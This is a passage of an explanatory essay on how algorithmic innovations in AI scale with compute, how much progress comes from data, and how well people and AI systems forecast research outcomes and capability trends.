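Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic gains are "sub-multiplicative", meaning that the combined gain is smaller than the product of the individual gains. This result fits innovations that are complements, although the term suggests substitutes, because they measured gains by removing parts from a modern system. Their analogy also describes complements, since its parts work best with each other. Someone adding the same innovations to the 2017 Transformer one at a time might have found that each did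 little until the others were in place.

The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many models of different sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead, the modern version was 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, which raises the ratio from 0.37 to 0.76. This may be the fairer comparison, because they did not fit curves for most of the separate changes.

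How useful an innovation is can also depend on the type of network it is combined with. Adam, a popular method of adjusting a network's weights, helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other methods. Someone who tested Adam only on LSTMs would have had little reason to think it important.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues treat an innovation's gain as a function *f*(*C*) of compute, rather than the single number used so far, so the new method with *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP performs as well as the old method with *C* FLOP. An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of compute.

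They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute. They estimated that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on their text, so the curves describe the excess above this floor:

LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's curve starts higher but falls faster. To find the gain, set the Transformer's excess loss equal to that of an LSTM trained with *C* FLOP, solve for the compute the Transformer needs, and divide *C* by the answer:

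f(C) = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

The gain is about 7 at 10^16 FLOP, 26 at 10^18, 93 at 10^20 and 340 at 10^22. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it.

The gain also depends on which model's performance is the target. A Transformer needs 340 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP. But by the same curves, an LSTM would need more than 3,000 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, because the LSTM improves so slowly with more compute.

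The newer parts of the Transformer don't behave like this. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as roughly constant. Using Adam instead of an older method of adjusting weights also made little difference to the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent innovation, a change in how to divide compute between more weights and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into more weights. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, testing a model called Chinchilla, found that weights and text should grow at about the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from switching is about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23. The two rules were hard to tell apart at the scale of Kaplan's experiments.

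Gundlach and colleagues then estimated a total gain of about 3,360 at a scale of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, the two scale-dependent innovations, account for 88 percent of the total. At small scale, they could find a total gain of only about 76, even after adding generous estimates from other studies for better text and other innovations.

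People training very small models have therefore benefited much less from a decade of research. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20 times over the decade, less than the roughly 32 times that Moore's law, the regular improvement in computer chips, would give.

The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers with the same design appears to gain about 63 percent in efficiency a year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage over LSTMs rises with compute. Their efficiency doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers. Companies could therefore appear to make steady algorithmic progress just by using more compute on one old invention.

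### What a small test can miss

Researchers usually try ideas on small models first because large ones are expensive, and an idea whose benefit depends on scale can look unimpressive in those tests. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some ideas might even make small models worse while making large ones better.

Suppose someone invents a design whose excess loss is 200 · C^(−0.11), where C is training compute in FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP, it would need about seven times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach the same loss, and most researchers would drop it. It would catch up at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At 10^26, roughly the size of today's largest training runs, it would need only a fifth as much compute as the Transformer. Researchers running only small tests would miss this unless they compared the slopes of the curves as well as the results.

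Small tests would have led researchers to underrate the Transformer but not to miss it, since it beat the LSTM by a factor of about 7 even in those tests. Chain-of-thought prompting is a better example of an innovation that small tests would miss, because it did nothing for smaller models or made them worse. Zhao and colleagues may have found others, since two of the changes that failed most clearly in their tests were ones whose inventors reported benefits in far larger models. One was a richer set of connections between layers, but Zhao and colleagues could reproduce only part of the design, so their result doesn't settle whether it works at scale.

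Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. A University of Chicago team concluded in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a literature review for Epoch AI, that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

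Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that if the gains from algorithmic ideas don't depend on scale, researchers draw on a fixed pool of ideas, and bigger experiments don't make any particular idea easier to find. If the gains do depend on scale, each increase in compute makes new ideas worth using and good ideas easier to recognise, so researchers may miss an idea at one scale and find it obvious at the next. According to Forethought, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, so somebody would almost certainly have invented the Transformer by now if nobody had done so earlier.

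This also weakens forecasts from past rates of progress. If compute stopped growing, the past rate would probably overestimate future progress, since much of it came from scaling up old ideas. If compute keeps growing, a new pool of ideas might be larger or better than earlier ones, but past progress gives little evidence about whether it will be. Forethought argues that this affects whether governments can slow AI by limiting compute or research.

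### How far to trust the extrapolation

There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale within the tested range. The curves fit the data closely, and an earlier study of speech recognition also found that Transformers improved faster than LSTMs as they grew. The figure of 340 at 10^22 FLOP is much less certain, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped four or five orders of magnitude below that. Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, called the extrapolation heroic. The rate at which the advantage grows might also change at larger scales.

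The effect of a small error in the exponents also grows over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 percent in each direction. When they kept the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they had measurements, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without fixing the curves there, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though that method contradicts their measurements. The two scale-dependent innovations made up most of the gain in every case.

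Even the gains thought to be constant may change with compute. If the small difference between the Retro and modern Transformers' scaling exponents were real, the gain from the newer parts would grow by about 80 percent between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP.

The LSTM's settings are another weak point. Researchers spent years learning how best to scale Transformers, but few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues say that better settings could narrow the gap. Revisions to the paper have also changed the result. A version for a 2026 machine-learning conference, also titled *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gave a total gain of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

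The total they set out to explain may also be wrong. Ho's 22,000 is about 6.5 times their 3,360, and they suggest that better text, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations could fill the gap. But the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that Ho's estimate could be about ten times too high, because the companies with the most compute also tend to have the best algorithms. An error that large would eliminate the gap.

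### Mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the mixture-of-experts design gives a constant gain of 2. In an ordinary, or "dense", Transformer, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have many more weights without using more compute per token.

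Other studies suggest that this gain grows with scale too. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) found that the gap between mixture-of-experts and dense models widened as models and training budgets grew. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models and found that the gain rose as a smaller share of the experts worked on each token and as compute increased.

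The best sizes and arrangements of parts also sometimes changed with compute. At 10^18 FLOP, the best design made every layer a mixture of experts. At 3 × 10^20, leaving two or three of the 60 layers dense was slightly better. But the best size of each expert stayed about the same across all the budgets Tian and colleagues tried.

They then tested their formula at a larger scale. From experiments with at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, they predicted that a certain mixture-of-experts design would be more than seven times as efficient as a dense model at 10^22 FLOP. They trained a model of this design, which used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights for each token, and compared it with a dense model of 6.1 billion weights trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This is stronger evidence than the LSTM extrapolation,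 because the prediction went only about thirty times beyond the compute used in the experiments and the team then checked it.

Researchers still disagree about how strongly the gain depends on scale. Forethought notes that Krajewski's results imply a gain of about 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, compared with Tian's 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues that in some conditions, adding experts mainly shifts the curve without changing its slope, which would make the gain the same at every scale. Replacing Gundlach's factor of 2 with Tian's 7 would raise the total gain from 3,360 to about 11,800, but Tian's recipe dates from after the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

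### Is it mostly the data?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that most pretraining progress came from better text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At the largest budget, the improvement in text from 2019 to 2025 was worth a factor of 12.0, and the improvement in recipes a factor of 3.7.

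Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training text, because loss on one collection isn't comparable with loss on another. They estimated the gain from better text at no more than about 3. Patel and Han avoided the problem by scoring answers to questions, though this method may favour text that resembles the questions.

Patel and Han conclude that text and recipes hardly interact, because separate effects for each recipe and each collection, added together, explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. But their figures for compute suggest otherwise. If the gains from text and recipes were independent, they would multiply to about 44. The measured improvement from changing both together was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is about 0.34 of the gain expected if they were independent.

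Both results can be true, because one is about scores and the other is about compute. If scores rise quickly with compute at first and then more slowly, two innovations can each add a fixed number of points and still save less compute together than their separate savings imply. Whether two innovations interact can therefore depend on whether their effects are measured in points or FLOP.

Patel and Han acknowledge that the bigger difficulty with their experiments is again scale. Small models have limited capacity, so what they are trained on matters a lot, while large models may do better with more text of lower quality. Some of the study's rankings may also change with scale. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse in their tests than OpenWebText, a much smaller collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They expect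 the order to reverse in larger models, for which OpenWebText is too small. They say the gain from recipes was modest because much of the work on recipes went into making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot show.

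## Can experts or AI systems tell which research will succeed?

Researchers find out how AI innovations interact by running experiments, which use compute, so they have to guess beforehand which experiments are worth running. Research taste is skill in choosing problems and experiments and in drawing conclusions from the results. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in AI systems, compares choosing a problem to picking a mountain, and choosing a method to picking a route up it.

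People's opinions of research ideas can be a poor guide to results. Kanke (2026) recounts in *rTaste* that expert researchers, judging blind, rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. A good test therefore collects forecasts first and then compares them with measured results. Since 2025, several teams have built such tests, partly because AI systems can now propose far more experiments than anyone can run.

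### Which of two ideas works better?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers. For each pair, forecasters see a research goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and descriptions of the two methods. They must say which method did better on most of the standard tests in the paper. Both methods come from the same paper, so one team had compared them under the same conditions. Wen and colleagues trained an AI system on 6,000 pairs and kept 1,585 for testing. Each test pair includes at least one method published after the system's original training data ended.

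They then asked 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 of the test pairs, with five people on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent. The AI system, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that could search older papers, was right on 29, or 64.4 percent.

Someone guessing by coin toss 45 times would be right between 16 and 29 times in about 96 percent of attempts. The experts' score is therefore what guessing would produce, and the system's is at the upper edge of what guessing could produce. The stronger evidence for the system is its score of 77 percent on the full test set, which is far too high to be luck.

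The experts had little shared intuition about which methods would win. Wen and colleagues report that each expert agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time, about as often as reviewers agree on conference papers. But the majority includes the expert's own vote, and five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time. Picking the best expert for each topic gives 60 percent accuracy, but Wen and colleagues could identify those experts only by scoring their answers to the same questions.

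Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent, and OpenAI's early reasoning models did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which may slightly understate the models' performance. They asked every question twice, with the methods in reverse order the second time, and marked inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent. Training on past results accounted for most of the improvement. When the model was trained to write out its reasoning first, it scored only 48 percent, perhaps because the explanations it learned from were poor.

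The trained system might have relied on superficial clues. To check, Wen and colleagues compared its accuracy when the newer method won with its accuracy when the older one won, made the same comparison for longer and shorter descriptions, and added the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods. The system slightly favoured longer descriptions, but none of these clues explained its success. On 35 unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6 percent of the time.

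Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar results with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A small model trained on most of the pairs was right on 77.1 percent of the rest, compared with 61.1 percent for the much larger GPT-5 without such training. But they split the ideas from each period between training and testing, so the model learned from results as recent as the ones it had to predict, which a real forecaster could not do.

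Both tests also leave out most failures. The losing method in a published comparison is usually good enough that somebody thought it worth beating, and neither collection includes ideas that researchers abandoned after a week.

### How large will the gain be?

A laboratory can know which of two ideas is better without knowing whether either is worth the compute. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, therefore asked models to predict a score. They chose eight old contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and started each with a middling solution. AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes, 269 of which gave usable results. Five models then predicted each new score from only the existing code, its score and the proposed change.

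The best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82 percent of ideas. Its R², the share of the variation that predictions and results have in common, was 0.49. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13.

An R² of 0.49 is more useful than it sounds. Suppose that the predicted and real gains both follow bell curves, and call the correlation between them *r*, which is the square root of R². An idea with a prediction *z* standard deviations above average will then have a real gain of about *r* · *z* standard deviations above average. In a group of ideas, the highest prediction is typically as far above average as the highest real gain. If that distance is *m*, then

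expected gain of the chosen idea = r · m = √0.49 · m = 0.7 · m

so a laboratory that runs only the model's favourite gets about 70 percent of what the best idea would have given, measured from the average idea. With 20 ideas, *m* is about 1.87, and the favourite is worth about 1.31 standard deviations. To do as well without forecasts, the laboratory would have to run six or seven ideas chosen at random and keep the best.

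The calculation assumes a bell curve, but most of the 269 changes did very little and a few did a lot, so it is least reliable for the rare large gains that a forecaster most wants to predict.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would show this pattern, because uncertain predictions should be closer to the average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the real gain averaged about 0.49/0.61, or 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too bold. A laboratory using the forecasts to choose experiments should therefore shrink them a little, but someone worried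 about surprises should still expect the biggest results to be larger than forecast.

The test was easier than real research in at least one way. Bansal and colleagues told the models to make the score worse in half the cases, so that good and bad outcomes would be about equally common. Predictability also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on classifying abusive comments but 0.39 on recognising dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ranged from 0.81 to 0.02 across tasks. A laboratory starting on a new kind of problem would not know in advance whether its forecaster could predict results well.

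### Reading a recipe and watching a run

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models' intuition about training. Each of its 500 questions describes an artificial data set and three complete recipes for training a small network on it, and asks which recipe will do best. Because the data are artificial, a model cannot remember the answer from a published paper. The strongest models chose correctly about 76 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

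Ren and colleagues found that accuracy with *k* options roughly follows

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

as if the model knew the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guessed the rest. By this formula, a score of 76 percent means that the model knows about 64 percent of the answers.

The leading models were much more accurate when the recipes differed only in the method of adjusting the weights (85 to 87 percent) than when they differed only in the design of the network (58 to 61 percent). Their predictions also depended little on the data. They had learned which recipes usually work, but not how recipes and data interact. Ren and colleagues made pairs of questions with the same recipes but different data sets. When the different data set changed which recipe won, accuracy fell to between 46 and 50 percent. Across all pairs, the models changed their choice only 6 to 23 percent of the time.

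Ren and colleagues also excluded close calls by keeping only questions where the same recipe won all ten repeated runs. Real choices between nearly equal recipes should therefore be harder.

A forecaster can wait until an experiment has begun. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and showed forecasters the first fifth of each, with its settings and code. They scored the forecasts with

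skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming that nothing changes)

so 0 means that the forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means that it was perfect. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, hardly better than a curve-fitting program that knew nothing about the experiment (0.62). On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitter in the main comparison 0.13. On runs that ordinary users had logged sparsely, every method lost most of its skill. No method could reliably pick out in advance the runs that would fail.

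The models' knowledge of training helped most where the visible part of the curve contained no clue. In one set of runs, Zhao and colleagues made a code change that took effect only after the part forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, two of the models ranked all 36 pairs of runs correctly. Always picking the run that was ahead at the end of the visible part would have been right 46 percent of the time.

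### Will it happen, how and when?

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) widened the question from single experiments to scientific advances. Their collection, CUSP, has 4,760 published events in eight fields from January 2024 to March 2026. They wrote questions about whether each event would happen, by what method and when, and scored six models on events that came after each model's training data ended.

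The models did best at predicting the method. When asked which of four approaches researchers later used, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 79.2 percent of the time. MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict a radically new idea without already having it. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem because its writer has read the paper and includes the idea among the options. When models had to propose an approach themselves, even GPT-5.4 averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely its proposal matched the one researchers used.

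When asked whether an advance would happen, every model scored near 50 percent, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent. Many of the questions describe a slightly altered version of a real finding, so these scores mostly show that models cannot predict the result of a particular experiment. For example, one real finding was that a certain kind of opioid compound strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025, and that somebody would show an altered version in which the compound did not strengthen pain relief. The scores don't show that models are equally bad at predicting whether a field will advance.

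The models also predict events too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4 and by three years for the older GPT-4o. Some of this lateness comes from the test itself, because CUSP contains only events that happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who reasonably allows for later dates will appear to predict too late. Wu and colleagues note that guessing the average date for every event would have scored far better than any model, but nobody could have known that average beforehand.

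### People and AI systems on the same questions

Wen's experts did worse than the AI system, but people have done better in other comparisons. In one of these, *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had experienced researchers compare 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and then tested whether models would choose the same ones.

| Test | Question | People | AI system | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
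| Wen and colleagues | Which of two methods won? | 48.9% (majority of five) | 64.4% (trained GPT-4.1) | 50% |
| Ren and colleagues | Which of three recipes is best? | 51% on average, 66% at best | 76% (leading models) | 33% |
| Wu and colleagues, AI events only | Will it happen? | 73% | 52.5% (GPT-4o) | 50% |
| Wu and colleagues, AI events only | Which of four methods? | 67% | 40% (GPT-4o) | 25% |
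| Baig and colleagues | Which proposal do researchers prefer? | 77% (estimated) | 60% (Claude Fable 5) | 50% |

The comparisons that people won favoured them. Wu and colleagues recruited their participants after many of the events had happened, and relied on them to skip any they recognised. They also compared people with GPT-4o, which was far weaker than GPT-5.4 on the larger set of questions. Baig's test counted the preferences of other experienced researchers as correct, so people should do well at it whether or not they can predict results. AI systems have done better than people on questions with measured results and no obvious way to answer from memory.

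The gap may be small on some kinds of questions. The best human in Ren's study answered 65 percent of the network design questions correctly, slightly more than the leading models. But that person was the best of ten and answered only 50 questions, perhaps 17 of them about design.

### What will researchers study next?

Funders often want to know where a field is heading, which depends on what researchers choose to study as well as on what works. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. Papers by people in the same area overlap only partly, so the study used that overlap as the human level. The proposals' overlap with the published papers was about 26 percent of that level in the literature cited and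 18 percent in ideas.

The agents matched human research more closely on problems than on solutions. In one area, agents that could see each other's work covered most of the tasks and most of the methods that people worked on, but only about half of the pairings of task and method. They hardly ever proposed the same concrete approach as a human paper. Human papers seldom shared an approach with each other either. In research on machine-learning systems, about 28 percent of human papers shared a problem with another paper and 4 percent shared an approach.

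A proposal that matches no later paper might be a good idea that everyone missed. Eleven reviewers rated the unmatched AI proposals 47 out of 100 for expected success and the unmatched human papers 72. The comparison favours people, since researchers have usually tried an idea before they publish it. The reviewers were not told which documents came from AI, but they judged 86 percent of the AI proposals to be written by AI, so they were not really blind. Zhong and colleagues mostly used small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

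Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked language models for five ideas at a time on 52 topics and checked them against papers from the next few months. Qwen2.5-14B, a small, old model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best, with at least one match in 95 percent of cases, against 76 percent for GPT-4.1. But it also wrote vaguer forecasts, and across all the forecasts checked, the most general came true about twice as often as the most specific (41 percent against 21 percent). Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen's lead came from vagueness. The scores also depend heavily on who judges, since an earlier group of human annotators barely agreed on whether a paper matched a forecast.

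Citations are a more precise measure of research success but a less meaningful one. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations fastest and found that they were bad at it. It also concluded that citations are probably a flawed measure of research taste.

### Agents judging their own experiments

If AI agents are to run research, they have to choose among their own ideas. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose five small experiments at a time. Each agent set a threshold for a positive result, estimated the probability of reaching it, and ranked its five experiments. Kanke then tried to run all 415 experiments, which removes the usual bias towards testing ideas that somebody liked.

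He measured the forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The agents averaged 0.192, against 0.240 for always forecasting the usual success rate. A fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the short descriptions did about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments and searched the literature.

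The rankings were less impressive. When three other AI systems judged the finished experiments, they rated the agent's top-ranked experiment most valuable 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and rank them highest, and obvious experiments were more likely to turn out as predicted.

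An agent that picks experiments whose results it can predict will learn little from running them. The AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Experiments that did so reached their thresholds less often. Kanke had no human researchers to compare with, and the judges saw the results before rating the experiments' value.

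### Searching well without predicting well

Good researchers can run an experiment, learn from it and choose a better one, so they do not need to know in advance which will work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill with eight research tasks, including choosing training text and making a model resist hostile requests. The AI system under test proposes experiments and reads the results, while a second AI system acts as a coding assistant, writing and running the code. The coding assistant is the same in every run. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks with the same coding assistant, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

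Their measure, the compute multiplier, applies the idea of a compute-equivalent gain to researchers. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, so on average it reached the experts' scores with less than half the compute. Each of its attempts cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

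The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every three months. Both the recent doubling time (between 1.7 and 5 months) and the multiplier of any single model (between 1.15 and 4.37 for Opus 5.5) are uncertain, because results varied widely between the eight tasks. Final scores, regardless of how fast a model reached them, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. The models have mostly become faster at getting the results a good expert can get.

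Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction separately, using 1,173 of the experiments from these attempts. They gave models the earlier results from an attempt and had them predict the score of a later experiment. They measured the error as a fraction of the usual change from one score to the next. Assuming that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61, and chance variation in training and scoring keeps the error from falling below about 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. On the current trend, models will have closed 90 percent of it around October 2030.

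The search multiplier has therefore grown several times over in a year, while prediction has improved only gradually. The two abilities are connected, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one model think longer between experiments, it began writing down numerical predictions and rules for stopping a run early. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, although the uncertainty range includes no improvement. But searching well requires only a rough idea of what to try next and the ability to learn from the results.

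The tasks suit searchers because they give quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Frontier research more often resembles the version with hidden scoring, because researchers must invent their own measures of progress. It also uses far more than one chip, and an idea that looks good on one chip may fail at scale.

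The tasks also did not require much invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system sort 540 of the models' chosen solutions by how new they were. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined published parts, and a few changed a published part. None contained an entirely new part, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts. The human experts did not invent new parts either. Of their solutions, 72 percent combined published parts, 20 percent tuned known recipes and 8 percent changed a part. The multiplier of 2.3 is therefore evidence about recombining known ideas, and it doesn't show whether people or AI systems would be better at finding the next Transformer.

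### Will automated research make invention easier to foresee?

AI companies already let their systems do research. Anthropic has had Claude, working on its own, train other models to do better on tests for deception, flattery and similar failures. Some people think such systems will make invention more predictable because they learn which ideas work.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, set out the economics of this view. They treat invention as a search through a huge number of combinations, in which a prediction model works like a map. The model ranks the combinations by their chance of success, and researchers test them from the top down. If a test costs *c* and a success is worth *V*, a combination with a chance *p* of working is worth testing when

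p · V ≥ c

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates work, a test costs $1 million and a success is worth $50 million. If nobody can tell which candidates are more promising, each has a 1 percent chance of working. Testing one is then worth $500,000 on average, less than the test costs, so nobody tests any of them. Suppose instead that an AI system can pick out 100 candidates that include 8 of the 10. Each of these has an 8 percent chance of working, and testing it is worth $4 million on average, so a company tests all 100. An outsider with the same list could predict before any tests that the inventions would come from those 100 candidates. The other two successes would go undiscovered among the remaining 900.

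If a success were worth $200 million, a company without a map would test all 1,000 candidates, and the map would cut that to 100. Better prediction can therefore lead to more experiments or fewer, as Agrawal and colleagues found.

The best evidence for such maps comes from fields with plenty of data. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, and one biologist said it took half an hour to solve a structure that had puzzled his laboratory for a decade. In AI research, predictions with an R² of 0.49 already provide a rough map. But Agrawal and colleagues warn that maps are poor wherever few people have experimented. Companies have little reason to test unpromising regions, even though the results would improve everyone's map, and they rarely publish their failures. The map is therefore weakest for unusual combinations, which produce a large share of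 breakthroughs.

The opposing view is that automated research will make discovery faster and harder to see. An idea that once went untried for years might be tested within days. In Kanke's study, a single agent proposed five experiments, and other systems ran and checked them, for about $15 in total. Even if forecasts became more accurate, outsiders would have less time to act on them.

Outsiders also cannot easily find out how much research AI systems are doing. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated research, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. According to Kanke,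 a separate METR assessment of four leading companies in early 2026 found no sign that any of them let agents set research agendas or budgets. Since then the search multiplier in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests has kept rising.

Research results may be easier for some people to predict than for others. Good predictions depend on records of past experiments, and the companies with the most records keep most of them private. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on public training runs, it predicted loss curves as well as the best commercial model. A company could train a model on its own, much larger collection. It would then foresee more of its own results, while more inventions would surprise everyone else.

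Outsiders with access to the same model as an automated laboratory may be able to guess many of the experiments the laboratory will try, because copies of the same AI system tend to have the same ideas. On one of Kanke's papers, the four larger models made eight separate attempts, and all eight began with the same experiment. Across the whole study, 44 percent of the proposed experiments appeared on lists of obvious next steps that models had written from the paper alone. Zhong and colleagues found that agents left to choose their own topics produced much less varied ideas than human researchers did. Guessing works less well if the laboratory uses an unreleased model or assigns its agents different topics, which made their ideas much more varied in Zhong's tests. Outsiders would still have to run the experiments to learn which of them worked.

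## Why do AI trends look smooth if single discoveries are surprises?

Forecasting how fast a field will improve is different from guessing which experiment will work. Knight expected uncertain cases to be more regular in groups than individually, and Popper's argument does not rule out forecasting a rate of improvement.

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested how well this works in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using cost records for 53 technologies. Costs often fall by a roughly constant percentage a year, as the cost of computing does under Moore's law. Farmer and Lafond therefore treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

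y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + noise

Each year the cost changes by its average rate *μ* plus some luck, and later years do not undo the luck. If a forecaster estimates *μ* from *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error *τ* years ahead is

variance = σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

where *σ* is the typical size of one year's luck. The *τ* counts the luck that piles up, and the *τ²/m* comes from having estimated the drift slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year ahead.

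A hypothetical technology with *μ* = −0.10, *σ* = 0.15 and 30 years of data should cost about 90 percent of today's price next year, with a two-in-three chance of costing between 78 and 105 percent. In ten years it should cost 37 percent, with the same chance of costing between 21 and 64 percent. To check the model, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from many past dates, using only the data available before each date, and compared them with what happened. The errors were about as large as their full model implied. That model gives even wider ranges, because one year's random change tends to carry over into the next.

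However, they left out technologies with no clear record of improvement, and a forecaster cannot know whether a young technology will turn out to be one of those. The model also assumes that the drift never changes.

### Two trends in AI

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year.

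If a forecaster in August 2025 had drawn a line from o1-mini's score (136.6) to GPT-5's and extended it to June 2026, it would have reached 162.4. The best model released by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. The match is partly luck, and Epoch AI calculated these scores with hindsight, but few forecasts of individual inventions are anywhere near as accurate.

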